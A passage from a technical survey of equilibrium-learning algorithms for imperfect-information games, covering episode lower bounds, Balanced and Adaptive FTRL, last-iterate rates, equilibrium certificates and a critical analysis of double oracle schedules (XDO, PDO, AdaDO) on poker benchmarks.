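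After n plays of a machine that pays half the time, the measured rate is typically off by 0.5/√n. A learner needs at least 25 plays to tell it from a machine that pays 60% of the time, and several times as many to be fairly sure. In general, each machine takes on the order of 1/ε² plays. Player 1 has 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 information sets, so S₁A₁ is 2,046, twice the number of machines. The learner therefore needs on the order of S₁A₁/ε² episodes.

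In the games used to prove the lower bound, player 2 never has a choice, so the bound also holds against a fixed opponent, and an equilibrium strategy for player 1 is a best response. Learning an ε-best response therefore takes on the order of S₁A₁/ε² episodes in the worst case. Balanced OMD achieves this up to powers of H and logarithms, because against a fixed opponent the average regret equals what player 1 could still gain by switching to a best response. So learning one best response takes as many episodes, up to those factors, as player 1's share of learning the whole equilibrium.

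When XDO, a double oracle method, learns its best responses from episodes, it can stop with a guarantee of ε only after computing best responses for both players that are accurate to within ε. In the worst case, this final check alone takes as many episodes as learning the equilibrium directly. If each of k rounds needs responses of the same accuracy, the bound on episodes for the best responses is k times that of the direct method, and solving the restricted games takes additional episodes.

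### When k best responses cost less than k times one

The lower bound doesn't prove that the factor of k is unavoidable. In the slot-machine game, player 2's strategy can't change, so the first best response remains correct in every later round. The factor of k would be unavoidable if player 2 secretly switched to a new one of k unrelated payoff tables in each round. Whether double oracle can be forced through such a sequence is a separate question.

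Early rounds can also use less accurate responses. If the permitted error halves in each round, each round takes four times as much computation as the one before, and all the rounds together take at most 4/3 as much as the last one. The saving disappears if the method needs many rounds at the final accuracy, for example because many small gains remain after the large ones.

A solver that controls both players can record both sides of every episode and reweight old episodes to fit the opponent's new mix. If the opponent now plays a recorded action with probability 0.9 instead of 0.1, the episode gets nine times the weight. With three such actions it gets 729 times the weight, and a few episodes dominate the estimate. If the old mix never played an action, there are no episodes with that action to reweight. Double oracle often adds such actions to the opponent's restricted game, so the old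 data has the fewest episodes for the play that the new response most needs to learn about.

The alternative is to estimate the game's rules, meaning chance's probabilities and the payoffs, which stay the same in every round. *Finding and Certifying (Near-)Optimal Strategies in Black-Box Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2021) does this with a number of episodes that grows with the square of the number of histories. The bound in *Posterior Sampling for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Li and Zhu, 2019) grows only linearly with the number of histories, but it assumes that the learner starts with correct beliefs about which games are likely.

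Leduc poker has 3,937 non-final histories and 936 information sets, with at most three actions at each information set. Ignoring constants, a round of best responses takes 2,808/ε² episodes. The proportional bound gives about 11,800/ε² episodes, as many as four rounds, while the quadratic bound equals about 17,000 rounds. In the no-limit hold'em endgame from the first section, with 5,750 histories per information set, even the proportional bound equals thousands of rounds. A learner with an accurate model could solve the model for an equilibrium without playing any more episodes. Running double oracle inside the model would then save computation but no episodes.

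**Warm starts.** A learner could continue from its previous response instead of learning each one from scratch. Pasteris and colleagues analyse a learner that does this. After each episode, it mixes a little uniform play into its strategy at the information sets it visited, so that abandoned actions can return. They bound its regret against a strategy that may change K − 1 times by (1/ρ + ρK)√(HAT), where A is the learner's total number of actions and ρ is a setting chosen in advance.

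For a double oracle run with k rounds, K = k. If k is known, the best setting is ρ = 1/√k, which gives a regret bound of 2√(kHAT). The average regret then falls to ε after 4kHA/ε² episodes, exactly k times the number for a single round. If the learner doesn't know k and uses ρ = 1, the number of episodes grows with (1 + k)², and ten rounds take about 30 times as many as one. The theorem therefore doesn't show that warm starts save episodes, although they may well help when successive best responses are similar. Like the bound against a single fixed strategy, it doesn't directly cover opponents who adapt, as they do in double oracle.

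The factor S₁ enters because the learner treats every information set separately. A neural network can apply what it learns in one situation to others. In 20-clone Leduc poker, McAleer and colleagues trained each best response for at most 100,000 episodes. If the players can see which clone was used, the sequence check, check, bet, raise can happen in 20⁴ = 160,000 ways with the same cards. The network cannot have visited them all, so it must have generalised. But interchangeable actions are an unusually easy case. With 1,024 unrelated slot machines, a network would have nothing to generalise from. Stopping when the reward levels off also does not guarantee a particular ε.

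### Learning without a map of the tree

Balanced exploration requires knowing how many information sets lie behind each action. One pass over the tree gives these counts, but a learner that can only play the game can't make that pass. In *Adapting to game trees in zero-sum imperfect information games*, Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2022) present two algorithms, one for when the shape of the tree is known and one for when it isn't. Both use follow the regularised leader (FTRL), which picks the strategy that minimises the total estimated loss so far plus a penalty for extreme strategies.

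Balanced FTRL calculates as if chance and the opponent led play to each next information set in proportion to the number of actions at and below it. Adaptive FTRL estimates how often they actually do. Whenever the learner reaches an information set and takes an action, it adds roughly one divided by its own probability of doing so to a running total. The step size at that information set shrinks as the total grows. Information sets that the opponent rarely lets the learner reach keep a large step size, so the learner ends up with roughly the balanced weights without knowing the tree in advance.

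The table shows the bounds with their powers of H. M is the number of actions summed over all information sets of both players. In six-sided Liar's Dice, M is 49,140 and H is 7.

| Algorithm | Episodes × ε² | Liar's Dice | Must know the tree's shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| IXOMD | H²S₁M, for players with equal numbers of information sets | 30 billion | no |
| Balanced CFR | H⁴M | 118 million | yes |
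| Balanced OMD | H³M | 17 million | yes |
| Adaptive FTRL | H²M | 2.4 million | no |
| Balanced FTRL | HM | 344,000 | yes |
| Lower bound | HM | 344,000 | |

The extra H in the lower bound comes from a different game. The learner chooses one of K actions at its first decision, then has no further choices and receives the same random payoff H times. Its total payoff ranges from 0 to H, so finding an action within ε of the best takes H²K/ε² episodes. Each of the K branches contains H actions, including forced ones, so the learner has HK actions in total, and H²K is H times that number. This construction needs information sets with different numbers of actions. If every information set has the same number, the factor H disappears from the lower bound, and Balanced FTRL with suitable step sizes matches that bound.

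In experiments on Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, Fiegel and colleagues found little difference between IXOMD, Balanced OMD and Balanced FTRL once they had tuned the step sizes for each game. Adaptive FTRL was slightly worse, and a modified version without a tight guarantee was slightly better. The theoretical step sizes were far too small for all of them. The bounds differ by a factor of almost 90,000 in Liar's Dice, so they are evidently of little use for predicting which method is faster on these games.

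*Efficient Near-Optimal Algorithm for Online Shortest Paths in Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Maiti, Fan and colleagues, 2025) considers a learner that sees only the loss of the complete strategy it chose in each episode. The algorithm represents each strategy as a path through a graph and adds shortcuts, so that even a long path has only about log N edges, where N is the number of strategies. Its regret over T episodes is on the order of √(ZT log N), where Z is the number of endings in the learner's own tree, so the average regret falls below ε after Z log N/ε² episodes. The best earlier regret guarantee for a fast algorithm was Z²√T, which means Z⁴/ε² episodes. The lopsided tree has 20 endings and 514 strategies that differ in play, so the factor in front of 1/ε² drops from 160,000 to about 180.

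All these bounds describe the hardest game of a given size. If one slot machine pays 30 percentage points more than any other, the learner can identify it after on the order of 1/0.3² ≈ 11 plays per machine, times a logarithmic factor, even if ε is 0.01 and the worst-case bound is 10,000. Bounds that depend on such gaps are called instance-dependent. They exist for matrix games when players see exact payoffs instead of samples. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) cites optimistic gradient methods whose error shrinks at each step by a constant factor that depends on the game.

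### The price of using the last strategy

The guarantees so far apply to the average of all strategies played. A table can store this average, but a neural network has to learn it separately, as in NFSP. Researchers have therefore recently studied last-iterate convergence, meaning how quickly the latest strategy itself approaches equilibrium.

In matrix games where each player sees only its own action and payoff, the average strategy's error falls as t^(−1/2) after t games. For the latest strategy, the best possible rates are t^(−1/3) in expectation and t^(−1/4) with high probability, according to *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026). Making the error ten times smaller takes 100 times as many games at the t^(−1/2) rate, 1,000 times as many at t^(−1/3) and 10,000 times as many at t^(−1/4).

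*Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, 2026) reaches the t^(−1/4) rate and extends it to extensive-form games. The algorithm adds a penalty that grows without limit as any probability approaches zero, so every action keeps a positive probability, and it weakens the penalty over time. The error bound is proportional to the total number of actions, so the number of episodes needed grows with the fourth power of both that number and 1/ε. Each update changes the strategy throughout the tree, whereas Balanced FTRL changes it only at the information sets just visited. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^(−1/4)) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026) obtains the same rate for a wider class of problems, in which the players choose points from convex sets such as the set of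 sequence weights.

The latest strategy converges more slowly because feedback is limited. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence* also gives an algorithm that reaches a rate of t^(−1/2) in matrix games if each player sees the opponent's actions. A program that plays against itself can record both players' actions, as *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* points out, so it can avoid the slower rate in these games.

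### Certificates

A worst-case bound fixes the number of episodes in advance. In 2020 and 2021, Zhang and Sandholm developed a different kind of guarantee, the equilibrium certificate. It consists of a pair of strategies and an explored part of the tree that together prove a bound on ε.

The proof relies on known payoff limits. To bound what player 1 could gain, the program computes player 1's best response as if every unexplored branch gave player 1 the highest possible payoff. For player 2's best response, it assumes those branches give player 1 the lowest possible payoff. The difference between the two values is at least the true exploitability. In Leduc poker, payoffs lie between −13 and 13. If chance and player 2 together let player 1 reach an unexplored branch with probability 1%, that branch can raise player 1's best-response value by at most 0.26. If the bound is too loose, the program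 explores the branches that contribute most to it. A double oracle method also searches outside its restricted game for better actions, but the certificate replaces part of that search with a worst-case assumption.

A certificate for an exact equilibrium can leave out an ending only if both players' strategies avoid it. If only one player avoids it, it can be left out of the other player's best-response calculation, but not out of the avoiding player's. Take the two equilibrium strategies for Kuhn poker from the first section, in which player 1 never opens with a bet. In each of the six deals, exactly one of the five endings is avoided by both players. With a jack against a queen, for example, it is check–bet–call, because player 2 never bets the queen and player 1 never calls with the jack. The certificate must include the other 24 of the 30 endings.

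Certificates can be far smaller in deep games without hidden information. In the game with six alternating turns and ten actions at each, both players have optimal strategies that never randomise. Fixing either player's optimal strategy leaves 10³ = 1,000 endings, and the two sets share one, so the certificate covers 1,999 of the million endings. In the matching game from the previous section, both players must mix all n actions, so an exact certificate must include all n² endings. The size depends on the support of the equilibrium, as it does for double oracle. A program that hasn't yet found the equilibrium will usually explore more than the smallest certificate contains.

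When chance's probabilities are unknown, the program has to estimate them from episodes and allow for the error. Zhang and Sandholm's 2021 algorithm builds confidence bounds for these probabilities, and its certificate then holds with high probability. In the worst case, the number of episodes the algorithm needs grows with the square of the number of histories and is much higher than for Balanced OMD. In an easy game, however, the algorithm can reach the target ε and stop after exploring a small part of the tree.

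## 2023: how often to compute a best response

A program with the whole game tree in memory can compute exact best responses instead of learning them from episodes, but it still has to decide how often to compute them. In a double oracle method that uses CFR, iterations on the restricted game improve the current strategies, and best responses in the full game find actions that the restricted game lacks. A program that rarely computes best responses may spend thousands of iterations refining strategies for a restricted game that lacks an important action, while one that computes them often does most of its work in full-game traversals that find nothing new. Tang and colleagues (2023) described this choice with a function m(j), the number of CFR iterations between two best-response computations in window j, and bounded the number of nodes visited for any such function.

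Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Compute each player's best response to uniformly random play. These two strategies form the first restricted game, which has one action at each information set.
2. Run CFR in the restricted game, starting from uniform strategies.
3. After every m(j) iterations, average the strategies of the current window, give all actions outside the restricted game probability zero, and compute both players' best responses in the full game.
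4. If a best response uses a new action, add it, discard the regrets and strategies, and start the next window at step 2. Otherwise continue the current window.

Tang and colleagues call m(j) a frequency, but it is an interval, so a larger m(j) means fewer best responses.

Frequent best responses can add actions that the players don't need. Suppose player 1 has only action a in the restricted game, while player 2 has x and y. Action a earns player 1 nothing against x and 1 against y, so player 2 should always play x. Outside the restricted game, player 1 has an action z that loses 1 against x and wins 5 against y. CFR starts with x and y equally likely. After one iteration, the best response is z, which earns 2 on average, compared with 1/2 for a. From the second iteration on, player 2 always plays x. After 50 iterations, y makes up 1% of player 2's average strategy, so z would lose 0.94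 on average and the best response is a. The number of windows, k, therefore depends on m(j), although the cost formulas use k for every schedule.

### Why a window has to end

Scale the payoffs so that the highest and lowest differ by 1, and let N = |A||S|²/ε². By the standard CFR bound, N iterations are enough to bring exploitability down to ε. A restricted game has no more information sets or actions than the full game, so N iterations are enough there too. It follows that a window can't last much longer than N iterations:

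1. After N iterations, no player can gain more than ε by switching to another strategy in the restricted game. This remains true in later iterations, because the bound on exploitability keeps falling.
2. The program computes best responses at least once in any m(j) consecutive iterations, so it does so by iteration N + m(j) − 1 of the window at the latest.
3. If a best response uses a new action, the window ends. If neither does, both best responses belong to the restricted game, so they gain at most ε. No other strategy in the full game gains more than a best response, so the average strategies are an ε-Nash equilibrium of the full game.

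Every window therefore ends, or produces the answer, within N + m(j) − 1 iterations. Over k windows, this gives at most kN − k + Σm(j) iterations, which is the bound in Tang and colleagues' theorem.

To get from iterations to nodes visited, they count a pass over the restricted game as at most |S| and a best-response computation as |S|. Window j contains at most (N + m(j) − 1)/m(j) best-response computations. Adding the two kinds of work and dropping a small negative term gives

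nodes visited ≤ k|A||S|³/ε² + |S| Σ m(j) + (|A||S|³/ε²) Σ 1/m(j)

The Σm(j) term covers the iterations the program may run before the next best response, and the Σ1/m(j) term covers the best responses themselves. A larger m(j) increases the first term and reduces the second.

The leading term, k|A||S|³/ε², doesn't depend on m(j). It is k times the bound for CFR on the full game, so no choice of m(j) gives double oracle a better bound than CFR. The proof treats every restricted game as if it were as large as the full one. Tang and colleagues removed this weakness in a 2024 follow-up by replacing |S| with X, the size of the last restricted game.

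### Three schedules

**A best response after every iteration (m = 1).** *Online Double Oracle* presents this schedule for matrix games, and Tang and colleagues extended it to game trees as XODO. XODO wastes almost no CFR iterations, because a window ends as soon as a best response contains a new action, but it computes best responses in every iteration.

XODO outputs the average over all windows, so its regret bound is a sum over windows. If window j lasts Tⱼ iterations, player i's regret in it is at most about |Sᵢ|√(aTⱼ), where a is the largest number of actions allowed at any information set. For a fixed total of T iterations, the sum of the √Tⱼ is at most √(kT), which it reaches when all k windows are equally long. The average regret therefore falls to ε within about ak|S|²/ε² iterations.

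Tang and colleagues then replace a with k, because each window adds at most one action at any information set. With the best responses included, this gives 2k²|S|³/ε² nodes. Since a also can't exceed |A|, 2k|A||S|³/ε² is a valid bound too, and it is smaller whenever k is greater than |A|. The general formula above gives the same result for m = 1 if the program outputs the average of the last window. Tang and colleagues' comparison lists XODO's cost as polynomial in k and their own method's cost as linear. In Leduc poker, where |A| is 3, both are linear in k, and the bounds differ by at most a factor of two.

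Tang and colleagues' periodic double oracle (PDO) computes a best response after every c iterations (m = c). Its bound is (1 + 1/c)k|A||S|³/ε² + ck|S|. With c = 50, the best responses add 2% to the leading term, while XODO's double it. PDO may run up to c − 1 more CFR iterations after the point where a best response would find a new action. These extra iterations are few compared with N but noticeable in practice, because real runs take far fewer than N iterations.

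XDO runs CFR until exploitability within the restricted game falls below a threshold, and only then computes a best response. In Tang and colleagues' version, the threshold starts at ε₀ and halves after every window, so each window can need four times as many iterations as the last. They set the number of iterations in window j to m(j) = 4ʲ|A||S|²/ε₀², using the size of the restricted game where available. The powers of 4 from j = 0 to k − 1 add up to (4ᵏ − 1)/3, and the published bound is k|A||S|³/ε² + 4ᵏ|A||S|³/ε₀². XDO computes best responses only k times under this schedule, but it can run a very large number of iterations to refine strategies for a restricted game that it is about to enlarge.

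The table gives the bounds for Kuhn poker, where |S| = 12 and |A| = 2, with 13 windows, ε = 0.01 and ε₀ = 1. Kuhn poker allows at most 13 windows, based on the count of actions in the section on XDO.

| Schedule | CFR iterations | Best-response computations | Nodes visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 1 | 37 million | 37 million | 899 million |
| m = 50 | 37 million | 749,000 | 458 million |
| XDO, halving without limit | 6.4 billion | 13 | 77 billion |
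| XDO, halving down to ε | 19 million | 13 | 226 million |
| CFR on the full game | 2.9 million | 0 | 35 million |

### Is XDO exponential?

Tang and colleagues conclude that the computation XDO needs can grow exponentially with the number of information sets, since k can in principle grow with the game. The 4ᵏ comes entirely from the halving rule, which they took from the program McAleer and colleagues released. The published pseudocode instead solves every restricted game to the same accuracy ε.

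With a fixed ε, the proof above applies almost unchanged. In each window, CFR reaches the threshold after at most N iterations, and the program then computes one pair of best responses, which either adds an action or ends the run. The total is at most k|A||S|³/ε² + k|S| nodes, with the same leading term as PDO's. If the program checks whether it has reached the threshold, it must also compute best responses within the restricted game. It can limit their number by checking after 1, 2, 4, 8, … iterations, or avoid them by running all N iterations.

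Halving the threshold also does no harm if it stops at ε. For windows with thresholds above ε, the bound on iterations quadruples from one window to the next. The last of these windows takes fewer than N iterations, so together they take fewer than 4/3 × N. Each later window takes at most N. In the Kuhn example, the seven windows with thresholds from 1 to 1/64 together take about half as many iterations as one window at ε = 0.01. This is why halving down to ε gives a smaller bound than using ε from the start.

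Without a lower limit, the threshold after 20 halvings is about a millionth of ε₀. If the user wants an accuracy of 0.001, most of the computation goes into solving restricted games more precisely than needed, and the program then replaces those games. The exponential term is a defect of the halving rule, not of XDO's design, and one extra line of code that sets a lower limit removes it.

The term is also only an upper limit, although Tang and colleagues present it as the least that XDO needs. They report that XDO took 16 rounds to reach an accuracy of 0.001 in Leduc poker, and they point out that 4¹⁶ is more than a billion. With the full game's 936 information sets and three actions, and ε₀ = 1, the formula gives 2.8 × 10¹⁵ CFR iterations for the last round, which would take about 90,000 years at a thousand iterations per second. Their run finished, so CFR must have reached the thresholds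 in far fewer iterations than the bound.

McAleer and colleagues describe another rule in the *Supplementary Materials For XDO*. The threshold starts at 0.35, and each round multiplies it by 0.98, which raises the bound on CFR iterations by about 4% per round. After 20 rounds, the bound has grown by a factor of 2.2, compared with 10¹² when the threshold is halved each round. The bound still grows exponentially, but the threshold takes 290 rounds to fall to 0.001.

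XDO's second stopping condition requires exploitability to be lower in the restricted game than in the full game. This keeps the program from leaving a restricted game that already contains everything it needs. It also limits the length of a window, because as long as exploitability in the full game is above ε, N iterations are enough to meet the condition. After 20 rounds, the threshold is still 0.23, so in an accurate run this second condition determines when most rounds end. Tang and colleagues' formula for XDO omits the extra best responses that these checks require.

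### How many windows there can be

The claim that the cost is exponential in |S|, and not just in k, relies on Tang and colleagues' lemma that k is at most |S|. They argue that each new window adds at least one action and that the set of allowed actions can't exceed |S|. But the number of allowed actions can exceed |S|, the number of information sets, since a player may have many actions at each.

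The matching game from the section on XDO, in which player 1 wins N − 1 for a match and loses 1 otherwise, is an N-by-N matrix game with |S| = 2. In its only equilibrium, both players choose all N actions with equal probability. A window adds at most one action per player, so finding this equilibrium takes at least N windows. Tang and colleagues use the same argument to prove the lemma's lower bound on k. For this game, the lemma therefore requires k to be at least N and at most 2, which is impossible when N > 2.

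The contradiction remains even if an approximate equilibrium is enough. If player 2 uses only r actions, player 1 can guess correctly with probability at least 1/r. With payoffs scaled to a range of 1, player 1's best response earns at least 1/r − 1/N. For N = 1,000 actions and an exploitability of 0.01, r must be at least 91, so the run needs at least 91 windows. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, found the same pattern for plain double oracle in a similar game, where 2t rounds lead to a 1/t-equilibrium.

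A safe limit on k must be based on the number of actions instead of the number of information sets. The bound given earlier for XDO's rounds, 1 + Σ(|A(s)| − 1), limits the number of windows under every schedule, and it equals 2N − 1 in the matching game. PDO's leading term is then about 16N²/ε², while using k ≤ |S| would give 16N/ε², which is too low by a factor of N. The cost is still polynomial in the size of the game, but |S| alone does not adequately measure that size. Tang and colleagues repeat the lemma in their 2024 paper.

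### Checking the reported values of k

Tang and colleagues list k and |S| for runs of XDO that reached an accuracy of 0.001, to show that k is usually well below |S|. As the first section noted, their column of information sets contains node counts. For Kuhn and Leduc poker, *Subgame solving without common knowledge* (2021) gives the same numbers of nodes and information sets as Xu and colleagues.

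| Game | Reported k | Reported information sets | Actual information sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 20 | 58 | 12 |
| Leduc poker | 16 | 9,457 | 936 |
| Leduc poker, every action duplicated | 17 | 468,517 | 25,326 |

The figures for the duplicated game follow from the rules. In each of the 30 possible deals, the first betting round has 97 nodes, and play can reach the second round in 40 ways. Each of these leads to one of four possible shared cards and then another 97 nodes. That makes 30 × (97 + 40 × 4 × 97) = 468,510 nodes, plus 7 chance nodes at the top, which matches the reported number. The players make decisions at 21 of the 97 nodes in a betting round. If they can see which copy of an action was used, there are 21 × 6 = 126 information sets in the first round and 40 × 21 × 30 = 25,200 in the second. The table also lists k = 34 and 60,533 information sets for Oshi-Zumo, but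 60,533 is probably a node count too.

With the correct count, Kuhn poker contradicts the lemma, since 20 is greater than 12. The 20 rounds also exceed the safe limit of 13 restricted games, so at least seven of them can't have had a new restricted game. This is probably because Tang and colleagues' pseudocode for XDO starts a new round whenever CFR reaches the threshold, even if the best responses haven't added an action. The reported k may therefore count how often the threshold was lowered. If so, it overstates the number of restricted games, at least in Kuhn poker, and 4 raised to that power has no bearing on how often the game grew.

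The mix-up also inflates estimates from the cost formulas. In Leduc poker, using 9,457 for |S| makes |S|³ about 1,000 times too large. If each pass visits every node, only one of the three factors should be the node count, and the result is still about 100 times too large.

### What the experiments measured

Tang and colleagues tested the schedules on five games. Besides Leduc poker, the version with duplicated actions, and Oshi-Zumo, they used two games that give players many options:

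- In Large Kuhn Poker, each player starts with 40 chips in the pot and can bet any amount they have left.
- In Sequential Blotto, players take turns committing forces of different strengths, in full view of each other. After each pair of moves, the difference between the two forces counts towards the final payoff.

All double oracle methods used CFR+ to solve the restricted games. The baselines were XDO, CFR+ on the full game, and extensive-form fictitious play, in which each player computes a best response to the opponent's average strategy in every iteration. The researchers plotted exploitability against wall time and against the number of nodes visited, including those visited to compute best responses.

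They first compared periods of 1, 10, 50 and 100 iterations. PDO with a period of 1 computes as many best responses as XODO and differs only in that it outputs the average of the last window. It converged faster than XODO, probably because XODO's average includes strategies from early windows, when the restricted game lacked important actions. PDO beat XODO by a large margin in every game except Kuhn poker, where the lead was smaller and the period made little difference. In Leduc poker, periods of 50 and 100 did best. With duplicated actions, a period of 50 reached low exploitability first. In Oshi-Zumo, long periods were slower at the start but reached the lowest exploitability.

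A rough count explains most of this. In McAleer and colleagues' experiments, XDO's last restricted game contained 85% of the states in Leduc poker and 43% in the version with duplicated actions. If PDO's restricted games are about as large, and computing a pair of best responses visits every node twice, the average number of nodes visited per CFR iteration is as follows.

| Period | Leduc poker | Leduc poker, duplicated actions |
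|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27,000 | 1,138,000 |
| 10 | 9,900 | 295,000 |
| 50 | 8,400 | 220,000 |
| 100 | 8,200 | 211,000 |

Increasing the period from 1 to 50 cuts the work per iteration by a factor of about three in Leduc poker and five in the duplicated game. The theoretical bound allows a factor of two at most, because it counts a pass over the restricted game as the same amount of work as a full set of best responses. Going from 50 to 100 cuts the work by only another 2% to 4% but doubles the minimum length of each window. If PDO needs as many windows in Oshi-Zumo as the 34 that Tang and colleagues report for XDO, it must run at least 3,400 iterations with a period of 100 before it can leave the last window, compared with 340 with a period of 10, which is consistent with the slow start.

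Tang and colleagues then compared PDO, with a period of 50, with its rivals:

| Game | PDO compared with XDO | PDO compared with CFR+ |
|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | much better | slightly better late in the run |
| Leduc poker, duplicated actions | much better | much better from the start |
| Oshi-Zumo | steadier, generally faster | better late in the run |
| Large Kuhn Poker | much better | not reported in the text |
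| Sequential Blotto | much better | not reported in the text |

PDO also beat fictitious play by a large margin in Leduc poker. In Sequential Blotto, XDO was still far more exploitable than PDO after visiting more than a million nodes. Duplicated actions suit double oracle because an equilibrium never needs more than one copy of an action, so at least half of the actions at every information set are unnecessary.

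These results are good evidence that XDO with a strict threshold computes best responses too rarely in the tested games, but weaker evidence against XDO in general. Tang and colleagues' pseudocode for XDO halves the threshold without a lower limit. If the program in the experiments did the same, part of PDO's lead over XDO comes from that rule, and a comparison with a version of XDO that stops halving at the target accuracy would show how much. The rule has less effect on the comparison with CFR+, where PDO's lead was small except in the duplicated game, which was built to have superfluous actions.

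In their 2024 paper, Tang and colleagues compared a tuned PDO with Linear CFR, which gives later iterations more weight. PDO reached an exploitability of 0.0001 first, although Linear CFR was ahead early on in Leduc poker and Oshi-Zumo. PDO's final strategy used as few as 33% of the available actions at an information set in Leduc poker and 25% in Oshi-Zumo, compared with 100% for Linear CFR. Linear CFR's average includes the uniform strategies of the first iteration, so every action keeps at least a tiny probability, whether or not the strategy needs it.

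Tang and colleagues chose PDO's period, c, by trying several values on the same games they reported results for, which gives PDO an advantage over methods without such a setting. The worst-case bound is too far above the computation actually needed to guide the choice of c, so they treat it as a setting to tune for each game.

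## 2024: a best-response schedule that adapts to the restricted game

A fixed period has to suit every restricted game in a run, from the first, with one action at each information set, to the last, which may be hundreds of times larger. In 2024, Tang and colleagues replaced it with an interval that the program recalculates in every window. They call the method Adaptive Double Oracle (AdaDO). In window j, the program computes best responses after every

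m(j) = √|Aⱼ| · |Sⱼ| / ε

iterations of CFR, where |Sⱼ| is the number of information sets in the current restricted game and |Aⱼ| is the largest number of actions at any of them. The program counts both during its first pass over the restricted game. The user has to choose the target accuracy ε before the run, because the interval depends on it.

### Where the interval comes from

In the worst case, CFR needs Nⱼ = |Aⱼ||Sⱼ|²/ε² iterations to bring exploitability in the restricted game down to ε. As the previous section showed, the window then lasts at most Nⱼ + m(j) − 1 iterations. The choice of m(j) affects two parts of the work:

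- **Surplus iterations.** The program may run up to m(j) − 1 more iterations than it needs before the next best response. At |Sⱼ| nodes each, they come to about m(j)|Sⱼ| nodes.
- **Best responses.** The program computes them about Nⱼ/m(j) times. Tang and colleagues' proof counts each computation as |Sⱼ| nodes, for a total of Nⱼ|Sⱼ|/m(j).

Doubling the interval doubles the surplus iterations and halves the number of best responses. The sum is smallest when the two parts are equal, which happens at m(j) = √Nⱼ, the formula above. Each part then comes to √|Aⱼ||Sⱼ|²/ε nodes. Adding the Nⱼ iterations that CFR needs in any case, and replacing every |Sⱼ| with X, the size of the last and largest restricted game, gives a total over k windows of

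nodes visited ≤ k|A|X³/ε² + 2k√|A| X²/ε

For a restricted game with 100 information sets, three actions and ε = 0.1, Nⱼ is 3 million and the interval is 1,732 iterations. The CFR iterations visit 300 million nodes per window, and the second term adds 346,000. Computing a best response every 50 iterations would add about 6 million, or 2% of the CFR total. If a best response took no more work than a pass over the restricted game, almost any schedule would be good enough, as long as it didn't compute one in every iteration.

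Tang and colleagues write that AdaDO matches the lower bound for all schedules, but the AdaDO formula is the smallest value that an upper bound takes as m(j) varies. It doesn't rule out a schedule that finishes sooner. A lower bound normally means a limit that no algorithm can beat, like the one Bai and colleagues proved for learning from episodes.

The paper also defines X in two ways. Formally, X is the size of the final restricted game, and the proof needs this definition. Elsewhere, X is the size of the largest game built from the actions that equilibria use, which can be much smaller. In Bošanský and colleagues' largest poker game, player 1's final restricted game held eleven times as many sequences as the equilibrium used. Since the formula contains X³, underestimating X by a factor of eleven would make the bound more than a thousand times too small.

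### The price of a best response

In their 2023 proofs, Tang and colleagues counted a best response as |S| nodes, the size of the full game. The 2024 proof counts it as |Sⱼ|, the size of the restricted game. But an exact best response has to traverse the entire game tree, as Tang and colleagues note in their discussion of sampling.

The sum can be redone with |S| nodes for each best response. The correction below doesn't appear in the 2024 paper. It follows the same derivation with that one price changed. Surplus iterations still take m(j)|Sⱼ| nodes, but the best responses now take Nⱼ|S|/m(j). The two are equal at

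m(j) = √(|Aⱼ||Sⱼ||S|) / ε

and the total becomes

nodes visited ≤ k|A|X³/ε² + 2k·X^1.5·√(|A||S|)/ε + k|S|

Every window ends with a best response, so no schedule can avoid the last term if a best response visits |S| nodes. For a single window, the three terms sum to (√(|A|X³)/ε + √|S|)². The best schedule therefore visits at most twice as many nodes as the CFR iterations and one best response combined.

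The table continues the example with X = 100, |A| = 3 and ε = 0.1, and adds a full game of a million information sets. All figures are worst-case values for one window.

| Iterations between best responses | Best-response computations | Nodes visited for best responses | All nodes visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 million | 3 trillion | 3 trillion |
| 50 | 60,000 | 60 billion | 60 billion |
| 1,732 (AdaDO) | 1,733 | 1.73 billion | 2.03 billion |
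| 173,205 (corrected) | 18 | 18 million | 336 million |
| 3 million | 2 | 2 million | 602 million |

With AdaDO's interval, best responses account for 85% of the nodes visited, and the total is nearly seven times the 300 million that the published formula gives. The corrected interval is 100 times as long and reduces the total to a sixth. Even a program that waited for all 3 million iterations before looking for new actions would visit less than a third as many nodes as AdaDO.

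AdaDO's interval is too short when the full game is much larger than the restricted game, which is the case double oracle methods are meant for. Best responses dominate the computation once |S| exceeds √|A|X²/ε, which is about 173,000 here. The corrected interval also grows more slowly with the restricted game, because each surplus iteration takes more work while a best response takes the same. If the restricted game grows from 100 to 10,000 information sets, AdaDO's interval becomes 100 times as long and the corrected one only ten times as long.

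The figure of |S| nodes is approximate, since a plain walk visits histories and can skip some branches. A more general rule is m(j) = √(Nⱼ × P/Q), where P is the number of nodes that a pair of best responses visits and Q is the number that one CFR iteration visits in the restricted game. A program can measure both. In the game with ten actions at each of six alternating turns, a best response to a strategy with two actions at each turn visits 8,000 leaves, and the restricted game has 64. If the program counts one such walk per iteration, the ratio is 125 and the best interval is about eleven times AdaDO's.

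The correction is small in benchmark games, so experiments on them could hardly have revealed the mistake. If the restricted game holds 85% of the nodes in Leduc poker, as XDO's did, P/Q is about 2.4 and the best interval is 1.5 times AdaDO's. In the version with duplicated actions, where XDO's restricted game held 43% of the nodes, the best interval is 2.2 times AdaDO's.

### When the bound is better than CFR's

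CFR on the full game visits at most |A||S|³/ε² nodes. Comparing the leading terms, Tang and colleagues conclude that double oracle visits fewer nodes when kX³ is below |S|³. With 16 windows, the last restricted game must contain less than 40% of the full game's information sets.

If each best response is counted in full, the condition becomes k(√(|A|X³)/ε + √|S|)² < |A||S|³/ε². In the example, this lowers the limit only slightly, from a trillion windows to 890 billion. The limit is so high because CFR's bound for the full game is 3 × 10²⁰ nodes, far more than any plausible number of best responses would add.

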